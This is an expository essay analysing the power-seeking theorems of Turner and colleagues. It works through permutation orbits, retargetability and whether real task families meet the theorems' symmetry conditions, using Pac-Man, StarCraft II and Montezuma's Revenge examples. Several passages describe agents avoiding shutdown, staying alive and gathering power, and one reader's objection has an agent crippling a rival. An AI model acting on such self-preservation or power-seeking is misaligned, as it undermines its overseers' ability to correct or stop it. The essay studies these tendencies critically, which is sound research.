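# Permutation symmetry in power-seeking theorems and the tasks people assign to AI

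## The power-seeking theorems and the permutation condition

A power-seeking theorem is a mathematical result about how an artificial agent would behave under many objectives. The researcher fixes an environment, varies the objective, and counts how many objectives favor a given behavior. In the best-known results, the agent's best course under most objectives is to stay switched on, keep its options open or move to where it can achieve more. The theorems formalize the instrumental convergence thesis, an older idea from Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as survival and resources. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad lists four such papers published between 2015 and 2023 and asks how much they bear on whether AI might soon threaten humanity's existence.

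When a firm asks an AI system to write code until the tests pass, answer customers' questions or fill a quota of five hundred units, its objectives come from a small, structured family, not at random from every conceivable assignment of numbers to outcomes. In their theorems, Alexander Turner and his co-authors count objectives by relabelling, which means taking one objective, moving the same rewards around among the possible outcomes, and comparing the results. A theorem about most reward functions therefore applies to the firm's tasks only if the reward functions for those tasks form a family that contains enough relabelled versions of its own members. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, but possible objectives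 include far more than the ones people assign.

### States, rewards and optimal policies

The first of these theorems comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. The paper uses the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. This model, a Markov decision process, has a finite list of states, each a complete description of the situation. In the video game Pac-Man, a state would give the positions of the player, every ghost and every uneaten pellet. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state, either with certainty or with fixed probabilities. A policy is a rule that names an action for every state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number whenever it is in that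 state.

The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, so at γ = 0.5 a reward of 8 three steps ahead counts as 1. A policy's value at a state is the total discounted reward it collects from there onwards. An optimal policy achieves the highest value that any policy can reach from a state, and this is the state's optimal value. An agent with γ near 0 moves to the neighbouring state with the highest reward. For an agent that does not discount, Turner and colleagues use the average reward per step over the long run, which depends only on the states where the agent finally settles.

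An agent can choose to stay in some states for ever. A terminal state is one it cannot leave, because every action leads back to it. Modellers often represent a shut-down agent as being in a terminal state.

In one small environment from the paper, the agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads directly to a terminal state. The left exit leads to a pair of states, but the agent can settle in only one of them and must step back if it visits the other. The right exit leads to a similar pair, where the agent can settle in either state. Going right therefore allows everything that going left allows, with one extra possibility.

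### How the 2021 paper defines power

Philosophers often describe power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Turner and colleagues turn that into a formula. Optimal value measures how well an agent can do from a state under one reward function, so the average of optimal value over many reward functions measures how well it can do in general. They make two corrections. The agent has no control over the reward of the state it already occupies, so they subtract it. The total also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so they rescale it. With V(s) for the optimal value of state s under a reward function R, the definition reads:

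power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V(s) − R(s)]

In the small environment, let each state's reward be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In the terminal state the agent collects the same reward forever, so the state's power is the average of one draw, 1/2. In one of the right-hand states the agent can settle in whichever of two states has the larger reward, so the power is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. The left-hand state where the agent can settle has a power between these, (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the agent can collect the other left-hand state's reward only every second step.

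An action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much power. The comparison depends on which reward functions power is averaged over. If the only one gives a reward of 1 in the terminal state and 0 everywhere else, the terminal state has the most power under this definition.

It is also possible for the action that is optimal for most reward functions to lead to a state with less power. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going north leads to a state of power 3/4 and going north-east to one of power 2/3, when rewards are drawn uniformly at random and γ is 1. But north is optimal for only a third of the draws and north-east for two thirds, because for most reward functions the more powerful state is not on the shortest route. The theorems therefore do not hold by definition. They require structure in the environment,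 which Turner and colleagues identify as symmetry.

### Orbits, and the two main results

Power depends on the choice of reward functions, so a claim about what agents "tend" to do needs a way of counting reward functions that does not build in the answer. Turner and colleagues count by permutation. A permutation relabels the states, which moves a reward function's numbers to different states. If R assigns 1 to the terminal state and 0 to all others, then swapping the terminal state with a right-hand state gives a function that assigns 1 to that right-hand state and 0 to all others. The orbit of R is the set of all reward functions that relabelling can produce from R. With d states, an orbit has at most d × (d − 1) × … × 1 members, and fewer if some of the numbers are equal.

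Turner and colleagues then say that a claim holds "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly violate it. Every member counts equally. They grant in a footnote that people may be likelier to specify some members of an orbit than others, which is a separate difficulty. They also extend the method to probability distributions over reward functions, so that a person's uncertain beliefs about an agent's objective have an orbit too.

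The first main result compares two actions available in the same state. Suppose some relabelling of states turns the futures open after the first action into part of the futures open after the second. Then, at every discount rate, the second action seeks more power for most reward distributions, and it is also optimal more often. The claim about power requires that the agent cannot return to the original state after taking the first action. The claim about optimality requires that no third action from that state leads into either set of futures.

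If a reward function makes going left strictly best, swapping the rewards of each left-hand state and its counterpart on the right produces a function that makes going right strictly best. Reversing the swap recovers the original function, so two different functions that favour left never become the same function that favours right. Therefore, at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

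The second main result covers agents that maximise average reward. Such an agent eventually settles into a lasting pattern, either resting in one state or repeating a cycle of states forever. If one set of lasting patterns contains a copy of another, and the patterns in these two sets share no states with any others available to the agent, then for most reward functions the agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set. The agent therefore tends not to end up in any particular resting state, provided it could rest somewhere else.

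Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, so if it usually prefers to end up somewhere else, it must usually avoid the terminal state altogether. In Pac-Man, running into the nearest ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of lasting patterns within reach. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions in every orbit. The corollary is weaker for resting states the agent can leave. For most reward functions, a robot will not stay forever in one exact spot in the middle of a room, but it may pass through it.

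The theorem holds in every orbit, so no choice of starting reward function produces an orbit in which most members favor shutdown. But it doesn't determine whether any particular reward function favors shutdown. Pac-Man's ordinary score function, for example, is one member of one orbit, and finding out whether it belongs to the majority requires examining the function itself.

Turner and colleagues also list other limits. Their results assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, whereas most real tasks hide part of the situation. They also assume an optimal agent, and trained systems are seldom optimal. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online essay on the same line of work, judging the essay correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to its treatment of the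 reward function as what a trained agent pursues. This objection concerns how training works, so it would apply even if the family of reward functions were perfectly symmetrical.

### Counting the six versions in Pac-Man

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It simplifies Pac-Man to three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him immediately, and if he goes right, he survives and can finish at a cherry or an apple. Let A = {ghost} and B = {cherry, apple}. The agent can reach B only by staying alive, which counts as keeping power here.

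The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three endings in six ways, and these six assignments make up the whole orbit.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Agent that maximises reward | Agent that minimises reward | Satisficer with threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost (A) | apple (B) | ghost or cherry, even odds |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost (A) | cherry (B) | ghost or apple, even odds |
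| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry (B) | apple (B) | ghost or cherry, even odds |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple (B) | cherry (B) | ghost or apple, even odds |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry (B) | ghost (A) | cherry or apple (B) |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple (B) | ghost (A) | cherry or apple (B) |

For the maximiser, two versions of the reward function make death the best ending and four make survival best. Swapping the ghost's reward with either the cherry's or the apple's matches each version that favours death with two survival versions of its own. With rewards listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple, these swaps turn (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10), and they turn (10, 0, 5) into (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10).

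Any three different rewards, not just 10, 5 and 0, produce an orbit in which four members favour fruit and two favour the ghost. Repeated rewards make the orbit smaller but don't reverse the result. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 produce an orbit of three, in which one member favours the ghost and two favour fruit. Rewards of 10, 10 and 0 also produce an orbit of three, in which one member strictly favours fruit and two are ties between the ghost and a fruit. Three equal rewards produce a single tie. In every orbit, then, at least twice as many members strictly favour B as strictly favour A.

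The other columns show why Turner and Tadepalli thought the tendency towards survival did not depend on optimality. An agent that minimises reward also survives in four of the six versions. A satisficer, which picks at random among the options that meet a threshold, favours survival in two versions at a threshold of 3, is evenly split in four, and favours death in none. Turner and Tadepalli's caption claims a strict two-thirds majority for B under every rule they tabulate, but their own figures for the satisficer give one third, with ties making up the rest. Their formal claim still holds, because it ignores ties and requires only that at least twice as many versions favour survival as favour death, but the tendency is weaker than for a maximiser.

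Turner and Tadepalli call the property these rules share retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if permuting its objective can move its choice from A to B. The objective need not be a reward function. In one of their examples, the procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 as its setting and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers moves the choice to B, so five settings lead to B and one leads to A. A procedure that always picks A is not retargetable, because permuting its setting never changes its choice.

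### Why B must contain copies of A

For survival to be favoured, its options must match up with those of shutdown as well as outnumber them, as a small example shows.

Suppose that the agent chooses among lotteries over three outcomes instead of choosing an outcome directly, with each lottery written as a list of three probabilities. Set A holds one lottery, (1, 0, 0), which yields the first outcome for certain. Set B holds two, (0, 0.3, 0.7) and (0, 0.7, 0.3), which mix the second and third outcomes. The rewards 10, 8 and 0 can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. If the first outcome gets 10, A has the best lottery, since no mixture of 8 and 0 reaches 10. If it gets 8, A still has the best lottery, since the better one in B is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it gets 0, B does. Each case covers two of the six assignments, so A has the best lottery in four and B in two, although B has twice as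 many options.

With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the same sets give B the majority, because 7 is more than 5. But a tendency has to hold in every orbit, so a single orbit that goes the other way rules it out. Adding options to B would not necessarily help. If B gained a thousand more lotteries, all with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 on the second and third outcomes, the count would stay the same, because the best lottery in B for any reward function would still be one of the original two.

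B contains no copy of A. A permutation can turn (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) by moving the certainty to another outcome, but it cannot turn a certainty into a 70 per cent chance. If B consisted of (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), as it does in Pac-Man, it would contain two copies.

Turner and Tadepalli say that B contains n copies of A if there are n permutations that carry A onto n different parts of B. Each permutation can only swap outcomes in pairs or leave them alone, and it must leave the other n − 1 parts where they were. Each must also leave the agent's whole menu of options unchanged, so that a relabelled agent chooses from the same menu as before. Given n copies, and counting every possible reward function, they prove that in every orbit the reward functions that lead the agent to favour B outnumber those that lead it to favour A by at least n to one. This holds for any agent whose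 choice depends only on the expected reward of its options, including maximisers, minimisers, satisficers and agents that choose at random with a lean towards higher reward. A larger n gives a stronger result, because at least n/(n + 1) of the members of each orbit either favour B or are ties.

The argument needs a condition on the environment and a condition on the objectives. The existence of copies is the condition on the environment, and it concerns what the agent can bring about with and without power. The condition on the objectives is that when the proof relabels a reward function that favours A to obtain one that favours B, the new function must still belong to the collection under discussion. This always holds for the collection of all reward functions, but it may not hold for a narrower task family Θ.

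### What has to stay inside the family

Turner and Tadepalli give two definitions of retargetability, and the difference between them settles how much symmetry a task family needs.

Their definition 3.3 is the simple version. It takes Θ to be a set on which all the permutations act, and a footnote explains that Θ is therefore closed under permutation, meaning it contains every relabelled version of each of its members. The decision procedure is simply retargetable if one fixed permutation turns each member that favours A into a member that favours B. It follows only that every orbit has at least as many members favouring B as favouring A.

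Full closure is a strict condition. A family with a single reward function over three outcomes meets it only if all three rewards are equal. In Pac-Man, a sensible designer would admit only reward functions that assign zero reward to the ghost ending, listed first here. That family contains (0, 10, 5) but not (10, 0, 5), so definition 3.3 does not cover it.

Definition 3.5 is looser about the family and stricter about the count. Here Θ may be any subset of a larger, symmetrical set. For each reward function in Θ, consider the members of its orbit that lie inside Θ, and among those the ones that favour A. The procedure is n-fold retargetable if one can choose n permutations for that orbit such that:

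1. each permutation turns every one of those A-favouring members into a function that favours B;
2. each of the resulting functions belongs to Θ;
3. no two different permutations ever yield the same function, even when they start from different A-favouring members.

The second condition is the one that matters for real tasks, and it is much weaker than full closure. It doesn't require the family to contain relabelled versions of the members that favour B. Among the members that favour A, only the chosen permutations count, and with n = 2 there may be two of them out of millions. The choice can also differ between orbits, whereas definition 3.3 requires one permutation for the whole family.

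The maximiser can be two-fold retargetable over a family that is not closed under permutation. Let Θ consist of (10, 5, 0), (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10), in the order ghost, cherry, apple. Θ is not closed under permutation because it contains only half of the orbit. Its only A-favouring member is (10, 5, 0). Swapping ghost with cherry gives the second member, and swapping ghost with apple gives the third. These two members are distinct and both favour survival, so the maximiser is two-fold retargetable over Θ.

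Turner and Tadepalli do not always use the looser condition. Their step from copies to a tendency, which covers maximisers, satisficers and the rest, assumes a family closed under every permutation or takes all reward functions. To get the general result for a narrow family, one can either show that the family is fully closed or look for suitable permutations orbit by orbit and check the three conditions directly. Families of feature-based rewards, which depend only on a few measured features of the outcome, need the second approach.

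### The proof by counting

Theorem 3.6 of the 2022 paper shows that if a decision procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B over Θ, in the sense of definition 3.5, then in every orbit at least n times as many of the members inside Θ favour B as favour A. The proof uses only counting.

Fix a reward function θ in the family. Among the members of its orbit that lie in Θ, let a be the number that favour A and b the number that favour B. Apply the first chosen permutation to each of the a members that favour A. Every result favours B by condition 1 and lies in Θ by condition 2. Each result is also in the same orbit, because applying one relabelling after another gives a relabelling. The results are therefore among the b members that favour B. They are all different, because a permutation can be undone, so two different reward functions can't give the same result. The first permutation therefore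 accounts for exactly a of the members that favour B.

The second permutation accounts for another a members, and so on up to the nth. Condition 3 ensures that these groups don't overlap, so B's side has at least n groups of a members each, and b is at least n × a. Optimal policies, rewards and power enter the argument only through the conditions.

Without condition 3, the theorem would be false. Consider the reward functions (10, 5, 0), (10, 0, 5), (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), which list the rewards for the ghost, the cherry and the apple in that order. The first two favour the ghost and the last two favour the cherry, a ratio of one to one. Swapping the rewards of ghost and cherry turns the first function into the third and the second into the fourth. Moving the ghost's reward to the cherry, the cherry's to the apple and the apple's to the ghost turns the first into the fourth and the second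 into the third. Each of the first two functions therefore has two different images, which would imply a ratio of two to one if condition 3 were dropped. Condition 3 excludes this case because the two permutations produce the same pair of functions.

Condition 2 fails in a simpler way. The relabelled functions exist and favour B, but they are not in the family, so they are not included in its count.

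### Families with few members on A's side

The definition behaves oddly at the edges, and narrow task families often lie near the edges.

If no member of Θ favours A, there is nothing to permute, so all three conditions hold trivially for every n. The theorem then implies only that b is at least n times zero, which is true but uninformative. The family whose one member is (0, 10, 5) satisfies the conditions in this way. So does the family whose one member gives all three endings the same reward. A maximiser is indifferent among those endings, so a and b are both zero, yet the family satisfies the conditions for a million-fold tendency towards survival.

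Suppose Θ has only one member, and it favours A, say (10, 5, 0). Condition 2 requires every chosen permutation to send this function to a member of Θ, which can only be the function itself. Condition 1 requires the result to favour B, but it favours A. The permutation condition therefore fails for every n. The conclusion also fails, because one function in Θ favours A and none favours B.

A family can contain an A-favouring member and still meet the condition. The family of three above has exactly one, and it passes because it also contains two relabelled versions of that member. The condition rules out an A-favouring member with no other member of its orbit in the family. For example, the family made up of (10, 5, 0) and (0, 7, 3) fails. The second function favours survival, but it is not a relabelling of the first, so the two belong to different orbits.

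### What follows when the condition fails

Theorem 3.6 shows only that the condition is sufficient for the tendency. Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as sufficient for power-seeking tendencies, and Turner and colleagues also claimed sufficient conditions in the earlier paper. Neither paper contains a converse, and a few more toy families show that the converse is false.

The tendency can hold even when the condition fails. Let Θ contain (10, 5, 0), (10, 0, 5), (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10). Two members favour the ghost and two favour fruit, so B has a majority in the papers' sense, which requires only that at least as many members favour B as favour A. Yet the condition fails with n = 1, because no single permutation takes both ghost-favouring members to fruit-favouring members of Θ. Swapping ghost and cherry works for the first but turns the second into (0, 10, 5), which is not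 in Θ. Swapping ghost and apple also works for the first but takes the second outside Θ. None of the remaining permutations works for both.

A family that fails the condition must have at least one A-favouring member, under which the agent does not seek power, because a family with no such member passes trivially. We can't infer from this which member that is, whether anyone will ever assign it, or anything about the other members.

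Turner and Tadepalli list non-retargetable decision procedures among the situations in which their results are "not concerning or not applicable". For a narrow family of objectives that fails the permutation condition, only "not applicable" is justified, because other arguments may still give grounds for concern. Power might be useful for a given task without any symmetry among objectives, and training might leave a system with goals other than the assigned one, drawn from the wider set of goals compatible with its training.

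The condition can fail even when the share of reward functions that favour survival is as close to 1 as one likes. The last example combines the one reward function that favours death, (10, 5, 0), with a thousand others that give the ghost 0, the cherry 10 and the apple a different value from 1.001 to 2, in steps of 0.001. All thousand make survival the best choice. None is a relabelling of (10, 5, 0), so that function has no partner in its orbit, and the condition fails for every n. If someone concluded from this failure alone that the agent would accept being shut down, they would be wrong about 1,000 of the 1,001 tasks.

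## The view that practical objectives are flexible enough

In January 2022, Turner took up the gap between his theorems and the objectives that designers use. He conceded that nobody who trains an agent writes down a separate reward for every state of the world. In an environment with a trillion states, doing so would be practically impossible. Designers instead reward what they can measure, such as eating dots in Pac-Man, scoring a touchdown in a football program, or solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. Most permutations of these objectives are functions that no designer would specify, because they give one state a high reward and another a low one with no rule to connect them. Turner therefore called it unrealistic to assume that the objectives people might specify are closed under permutation.

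He still expected his results to hold, because he thought the procedures for specifying objectives were "quite expressive" and the closure condition would therefore be met "in the appropriate situations". A designer who rewards only a few features can still weight them in many ways. Permuting these weights, instead of the states, may yield other objectives that a designer could plausibly choose. That would be enough for Theorem 3.6, which requires relabelled versions only of the objectives that favour A, the outcomes the agent can reach without gaining power.

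Turner and Tadepalli (2022) took the same approach in their NeurIPS paper. They added that it is easier to train competent agents with feature-based rewards than with typical reward functions, which would look like random noise to a person. If that is right, the agents worth worrying about will mostly come from feature-based rewards, so the argument has to hold for those rewards.

### Permuting weights instead of states

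A feature-based reward is a weighted sum of a few measurements of the state. For a state s, the reward is R(s) = α · feat(s), where feat(s) is the list of measurements and α is the list of weights.

Turner's example is a grid of six squares. The agent starts in the middle and can stay put or move along fixed arrows. A blank square lies to the left, with a triangle beyond it. Another blank square lies to the right, with a circle and a star beyond it. The agent maximises its average reward per step, so only the square where it finally settles matters.

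If every square can have any reward, the agent has two places to settle on the left and three on the right. The right side contains one copy of the left, with blank matching blank and triangle matching circle. That leaves only the star, and a second copy would need two squares. The theorem therefore guarantees only that going right is best for at least half of each orbit. A direct count gives a larger share, because when the five squares have different rewards, the highest is on the right in three fifths of the relabellings. Turner and Tadepalli conjectured a general rule for such fractional cases but did not prove it.

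Now suppose the designer rewards the agent only for the shape it stands on. The triangle has the features (1, 0, 0), the circle (0, 1, 0) and the star (0, 0, 1), and every blank square has (0, 0, 0). The designer chooses three weights, say 10, 5 and 0. As in Pac-Man, with the triangle in the ghost's place, going right is best in two thirds of the ways to assign these weights to the shapes. Turner showed that for any three weights, going right is best or tied for best in at least two thirds of the assignments. If all three weights are negative, for example, the two directions tie because the agent does best on a blank square, which it can find on either side.

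Allowing only shapes to earn rewards narrows the family of objectives but raises the guarantee from a half to two thirds. In the raw count, swapping the triangle with the circle and swapping it with the star both require the two blank squares to trade places, so the two copies overlap. When only shapes earn rewards, both blank squares always earn zero, so the overlap doesn't weaken the guarantee.

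Other features weaken the tendency. In Turner's example, a designer measures only whether the agent is dead or alive. The objective then has two weights, and swapping them turns every objective that favours death into one that favours life, and vice versa. The ratio of objectives favouring life to those favouring death is therefore one to one, although it might be a thousand to one or more for raw rewards in the same environment.

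### When the features match the environment's symmetry

Turner gave a sufficient condition for a symmetry of the environment to carry over to the features. Swapping states and then measuring features must give the same result as measuring features and then swapping them, which means that the two operations commute.

In the grid, let φ be the relabelling that swaps the triangle with the circle and the left blank square with the right one. Applying φ to the triangle gives the circle, whose features are (0, 1, 0). Measuring the triangle's features first gives (1, 0, 0), and swapping the first two also gives (0, 1, 0). The two orders give the same result for every other square too.

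In general, let P be the swap of features that corresponds to φ, so that feat(φ(s)) = P feat(s) for every state s. The relabelled reward function gives s the reward that φ(s) had before:

α · feat(φ(s)) = α · P feat(s) = (Pα) · feat(s)

The result is still a feature-based reward, with the same weights in a different order. If the designer could have chosen those weights in either order, the relabelled function belongs to the family, as definition 3.5 requires.

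Coordinates can also serve as features. In another of Turner's grids, the agent starts at (0, 0) and earns α₁x + α₂y for standing at (x, y). Going up leads only to (0, 1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and to further squares. With α₁ = −1 and α₂ = 3, going up is best. Swapping the weights makes (1, 0) worth 3 and (0, 1) worth −1, so going right is best. The same swap makes going right best for any weights under which the agent strictly prefers to go up, so at least as many members of each orbit favour right as favour up.

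The argument breaks down in a grid that looks just as symmetrical, where the agent can go left to (−1, 0) and on to (−1, −1), or right to (1, 0) and on to (1, 1). The two sides have the same layout, so the raw theorem applies. But for the square (−1, 0), swapping it with (1, 0) and then measuring gives (1, 0), whereas measuring it first and then swapping the two coordinates gives (0, −1).

If both weights are −1, the agent can earn 2 per step at (−1, −1) and nothing positive on the right, so it goes left. Exchanging two equal weights changes nothing, so this objective is the only one in its orbit, and no tendency to go right can hold there. Changing the sign of both weights would send the agent right, but that is not a permutation.

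### StarCraft II and Minecraft

Turner went on to two video games, where the sign of the weights again makes the difference. In StarCraft II, a strategy game, players gather resources and build armies. He imagined training an agent on a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end, with the opponent's strategy and every detail of the training fixed, so that only the weights vary. In Minecraft, a game of digging and building, he imagined one weight for the iron ore and one for the coal in chests within 100 blocks of the starting point after two in-game days. He ran neither experiment. These are his predictions:

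| Weights | StarCraft II | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | Training changes nothing, and the untrained agent soon loses | Training changes nothing, and the agent tends not to gain power |
| All negative | The agent throws its resources away and collects no more; after that, training is indifferent to defeat | The agent keeps ore and coal out of the chests and learns little else |
| At least one positive | The agent gathers as much of that resource as it can, which requires power | The agent tends to stay alive, if training is good enough |

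Permuting the weights never moves an objective from one row to another, because reordering a list of negative numbers leaves them all negative. The tendency to seek power therefore depends on which rows a designer might plausibly choose from. For example, a designer who wants an agent to collect ore will choose a positive weight.

In the bottom row, however, permutation contributes nothing to the prediction. Turner remarked that no list of weights with a positive entry trains an agent that tends to die, so there is no need to check whether its permuted versions are plausible. Because no member of the family favours A, the closure condition holds trivially, as Turner expected. The prediction comes from knowing that a StarCraft agent has to survive to hold a large stock of minerals at the end, and the theorem gives no further reason to believe the prediction.

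One reader disputed the row for negative weights. Suppose the agent starts with large stocks and gets more reward the less it has left at the end. A rival who can interfere with its efforts to use them up is a threat, so the agent has reason to cripple the rival before safely getting rid of its stocks. Even without a rival, the agent might build up its production to use up its stocks faster. The reader compared this with losing chess, where each player tries to lose pieces but the opening moves can look like ordinary play.

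Turner replied that he had assumed a fixed opponent and meant the claim only for StarCraft II as it is, where the starting stocks are small. The reader had already agreed that building one or two units would use up those stocks. Turner accepted that negative weights could encourage power-seeking in other games, and said one must consider the actual game before drawing a conclusion. So the sign of the weights alone does not determine whether an objective favours power, although here the objection increases the number of objectives that do.

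### Any set of plausible objectives

The same reasoning extends to objectives that don't involve features. For any set of objectives that designers might plausibly choose, Turner's general result requires the second condition of definition 3.5. Under this condition, if B contains n copies of A, each of the n swaps must turn every plausible objective that favours A into another plausible objective.

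Lemma B.7, in the appendix to the 2022 paper, states the result formally under four conditions, one of which is this closure requirement. The other three concern how the agent chooses. After a swap, the agent must favor the copy in B at least as much as it favored A before. It must favor B as a whole at least as much as any one copy, and swapping A with one copy must not make it favor the other copies less. If an agent decides by expected reward alone, these three conditions hold whenever the copies exist and the set of options is unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli's proof for fully closed families uses full closure only to satisfy the closure condition, so partial closure is enough.

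Since only the objectives that favour A need partners, adding a plausible objective that favours B can help to meet the closure requirement and never hinders it, while adding one that favours A makes it harder to meet. A wide range of objectives therefore helps Turner's case only if it includes the partners that the objectives favouring A need.

He also compared ways of describing what an agent cares about. In one example, an agent makes two moves, each up or down. If it first goes down, it dies, and its second move has no effect. If it first goes up, its second move takes it to one of two places. Counting both what the agent does and what it observes, there are four possible histories, two with death and two without. If objectives can assign any number to each history, there is no tendency to survive. If objectives depend only on observations, the two deaths become the same history, which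 leaves two ways to survive and one way to die.

Turner concluded that the tendency is absent for objectives over actions and observations together, strong for objectives over histories of observations, and moderate for rewards that depend only on states. It is weaker for state-based rewards than for objectives over histories of observations because an agent's long-run average reward depends only on where it ends up, and there are far fewer final states than histories. Another commenter asked whether the many objectives over actions and observations that ignore the actions would still favour survival. They would, since they are equivalent to objectives over histories of observations. Whether there is a tendency overall depends on which other objectives one counts alongside them.

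### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's most detailed example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids deadly traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game was notoriously hard for learning programs because rewards are rare. The outcomes in A are final screens that the agent can reach without leaving the first room, and those in B are final screens it can reach only by leaving. If any final screen can have any reward, an agent that maximises reward leaves in most cases, because B contains vastly more screens.

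With feature-based rewards, the designer chooses four weights, one per type of item, and the agent earns the weighted total of what it holds at the end. If it stays in the room, it can finish with one key or nothing, and if it leaves, it can finish with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet, or nothing. The options outside the room contain three copies of the options inside it. Turner and Tadepalli concluded that, for an agent that reliably maximises this reward, at least three times as many weightings in every orbit lead it to leave as to stay.

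They also considered a learning algorithm that can explore the three rooms to the right of the first, because trained agents do not reliably maximise reward. They allowed only positive weights, all different. They argued that if the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must have a higher weight than the sword. Swapping the two weights makes the sword more valuable, and since the algorithm can find the sword, it now trains an agent that leaves. The swapped weights are still positive and all different, so the family includes them. They excluded the all-zero reward, under which trained agents tend to stay in the first room. No permutation changes a list of zeros, so including it would break the condition.

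Swapping the weights matters less here than it seems to. Turner and Tadepalli also say that an agent that explores the extra rooms can finish with both the key and the sword. If both weights are positive, the two items together are worth more than the key alone, whichever weight is higher. A learner that reliably found the best result would therefore explore the extra rooms both before and after the swap. The argument requires a learner that is good enough to fetch the sword but tends to settle for a single item.

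They contrasted two algorithms. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, could not train agents to leave the first room, so no choice of weights could retarget it away from that room. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021, solved the game. It seemed highly retargetable because it can discover distant rooms and remember how to return to them.

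Turner and Tadepalli call this analysis semi-formal, and they trained no agents for it. They inferred their claim about DQN from its published score of zero in the game. They reasoned that an agent with this score never took the first key, and that every other item lies beyond a door that needs one. DQN would therefore receive zero reward under any weighting of the items and learn the same behaviour. This inference is plausible, but a score of zero after training does not strictly show that the agent never took the key while learning. They made a weaker claim about Go-Explore, that it is "probably good at exploring" under such rewards.

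### Whether more capable training is more retargetable

From this contrast, Turner and Tadepalli conjectured more generally that better training algorithms tend to be more retargetable. A simple learning problem shows how this could happen. An agent has five actions with fixed rewards, one in A and four in B. In each trial it usually takes the action that has done best so far, but with probability ε it tries one of the other four. After T trials it settles on the best action it has found. The chance that it never tried the best of the five is at most (1 − ε/4)^T.

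With ε at 0.1, this bound is about 78 per cent after 10 trials and about 8 per cent after 100. With enough trials, the agent almost always finds the action with the highest reward, and swapping rewards then changes its choice. Turner and Tadepalli proved that at least four times as many reward functions then lead the agent to B as to A. In this setting, more training makes the agent more retargetable, because an agent that has not yet found an action cannot respond to that action's reward.

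For realistic training, Turner and Tadepalli argued from usefulness. An algorithm that could only train agents to clean rooms would be of limited value, so a good algorithm has to work for many tasks. This suggests that changing the reward can lead its agents to many different outcomes. As an example, they imagined an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that earns 1 for the opening state and 0 everywhere else. Any reasonable algorithm will train it to stay put. If the reward is moved to the end of the game, most algorithms of the time would fail, but one that explored enough would train an agent to finish. Turner and Tadepalli thought the same held outside games. In their view, trained agents in 2022 were not dangerous because they could not learn the sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. They expected this protection to disappear as training improved, but presented this as speculation.

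Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained agent. A superhuman chess engine that can do nothing else is not a counterexample, because the algorithm that produced it might have produced something else from a different reward.

More seriously, better training helps with only part of the permutation condition. It makes an agent more likely to do what a relabelled objective rewards, but it adds no objectives to the family. If a company trains every agent to finish the game and never rewards one for staying put, a stronger algorithm gives it more agents that finish the game. The algorithm could also handle a reward for the opening state, but nobody assigns that objective. To apply the theorem's conclusion to real tasks, one also has to assume that people will use the flexibility, in particular that for each task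 that favours A they might also assign its relabelled versions.

Turner argues that practical objectives are flexible enough because their weights are easy to change. Later formal work often makes much stronger assumptions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that a random agent is equally likely to choose either of two options when relabelling turns the possible results of one into those of the other. The proof assumes that relabelling an objective never changes its probability. Turner only needs the relabelled weights to be plausible, which is far easier to defend for a designer choosing between iron and coal.

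Feature-based rewards also give zero weight to everything the designer did not list, whereas a system that understands instructions may take unlisted things into account. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether advanced systems would receive their goals as simple formal instructions. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused on moral grounds. This was one conversation about a hypothetical case, so it is weak evidence about what such a system would do. But the moral considerations GPT-4o raised might stay in place when the task changes.

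Fixed parts of an objective can block retargeting even if designers can set the task's weights however they like. Suppose the agent in Montezuma's Revenge loses a fixed number of points for leaving the first room, and can finish with the key alone or leave and finish with both key and sword. It leaves only if the sword is worth more than the penalty. If the key is worth 5 points, the sword 2 and the penalty is 4, the agent stays, and swapping the two weights makes it leave. If the penalty is 6, it stays under either weighting. The family of weights is closed under the swap with both penalties, but the swap changes what the agent does only when the penalty is 4.

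## The view that assigned tasks are too structured

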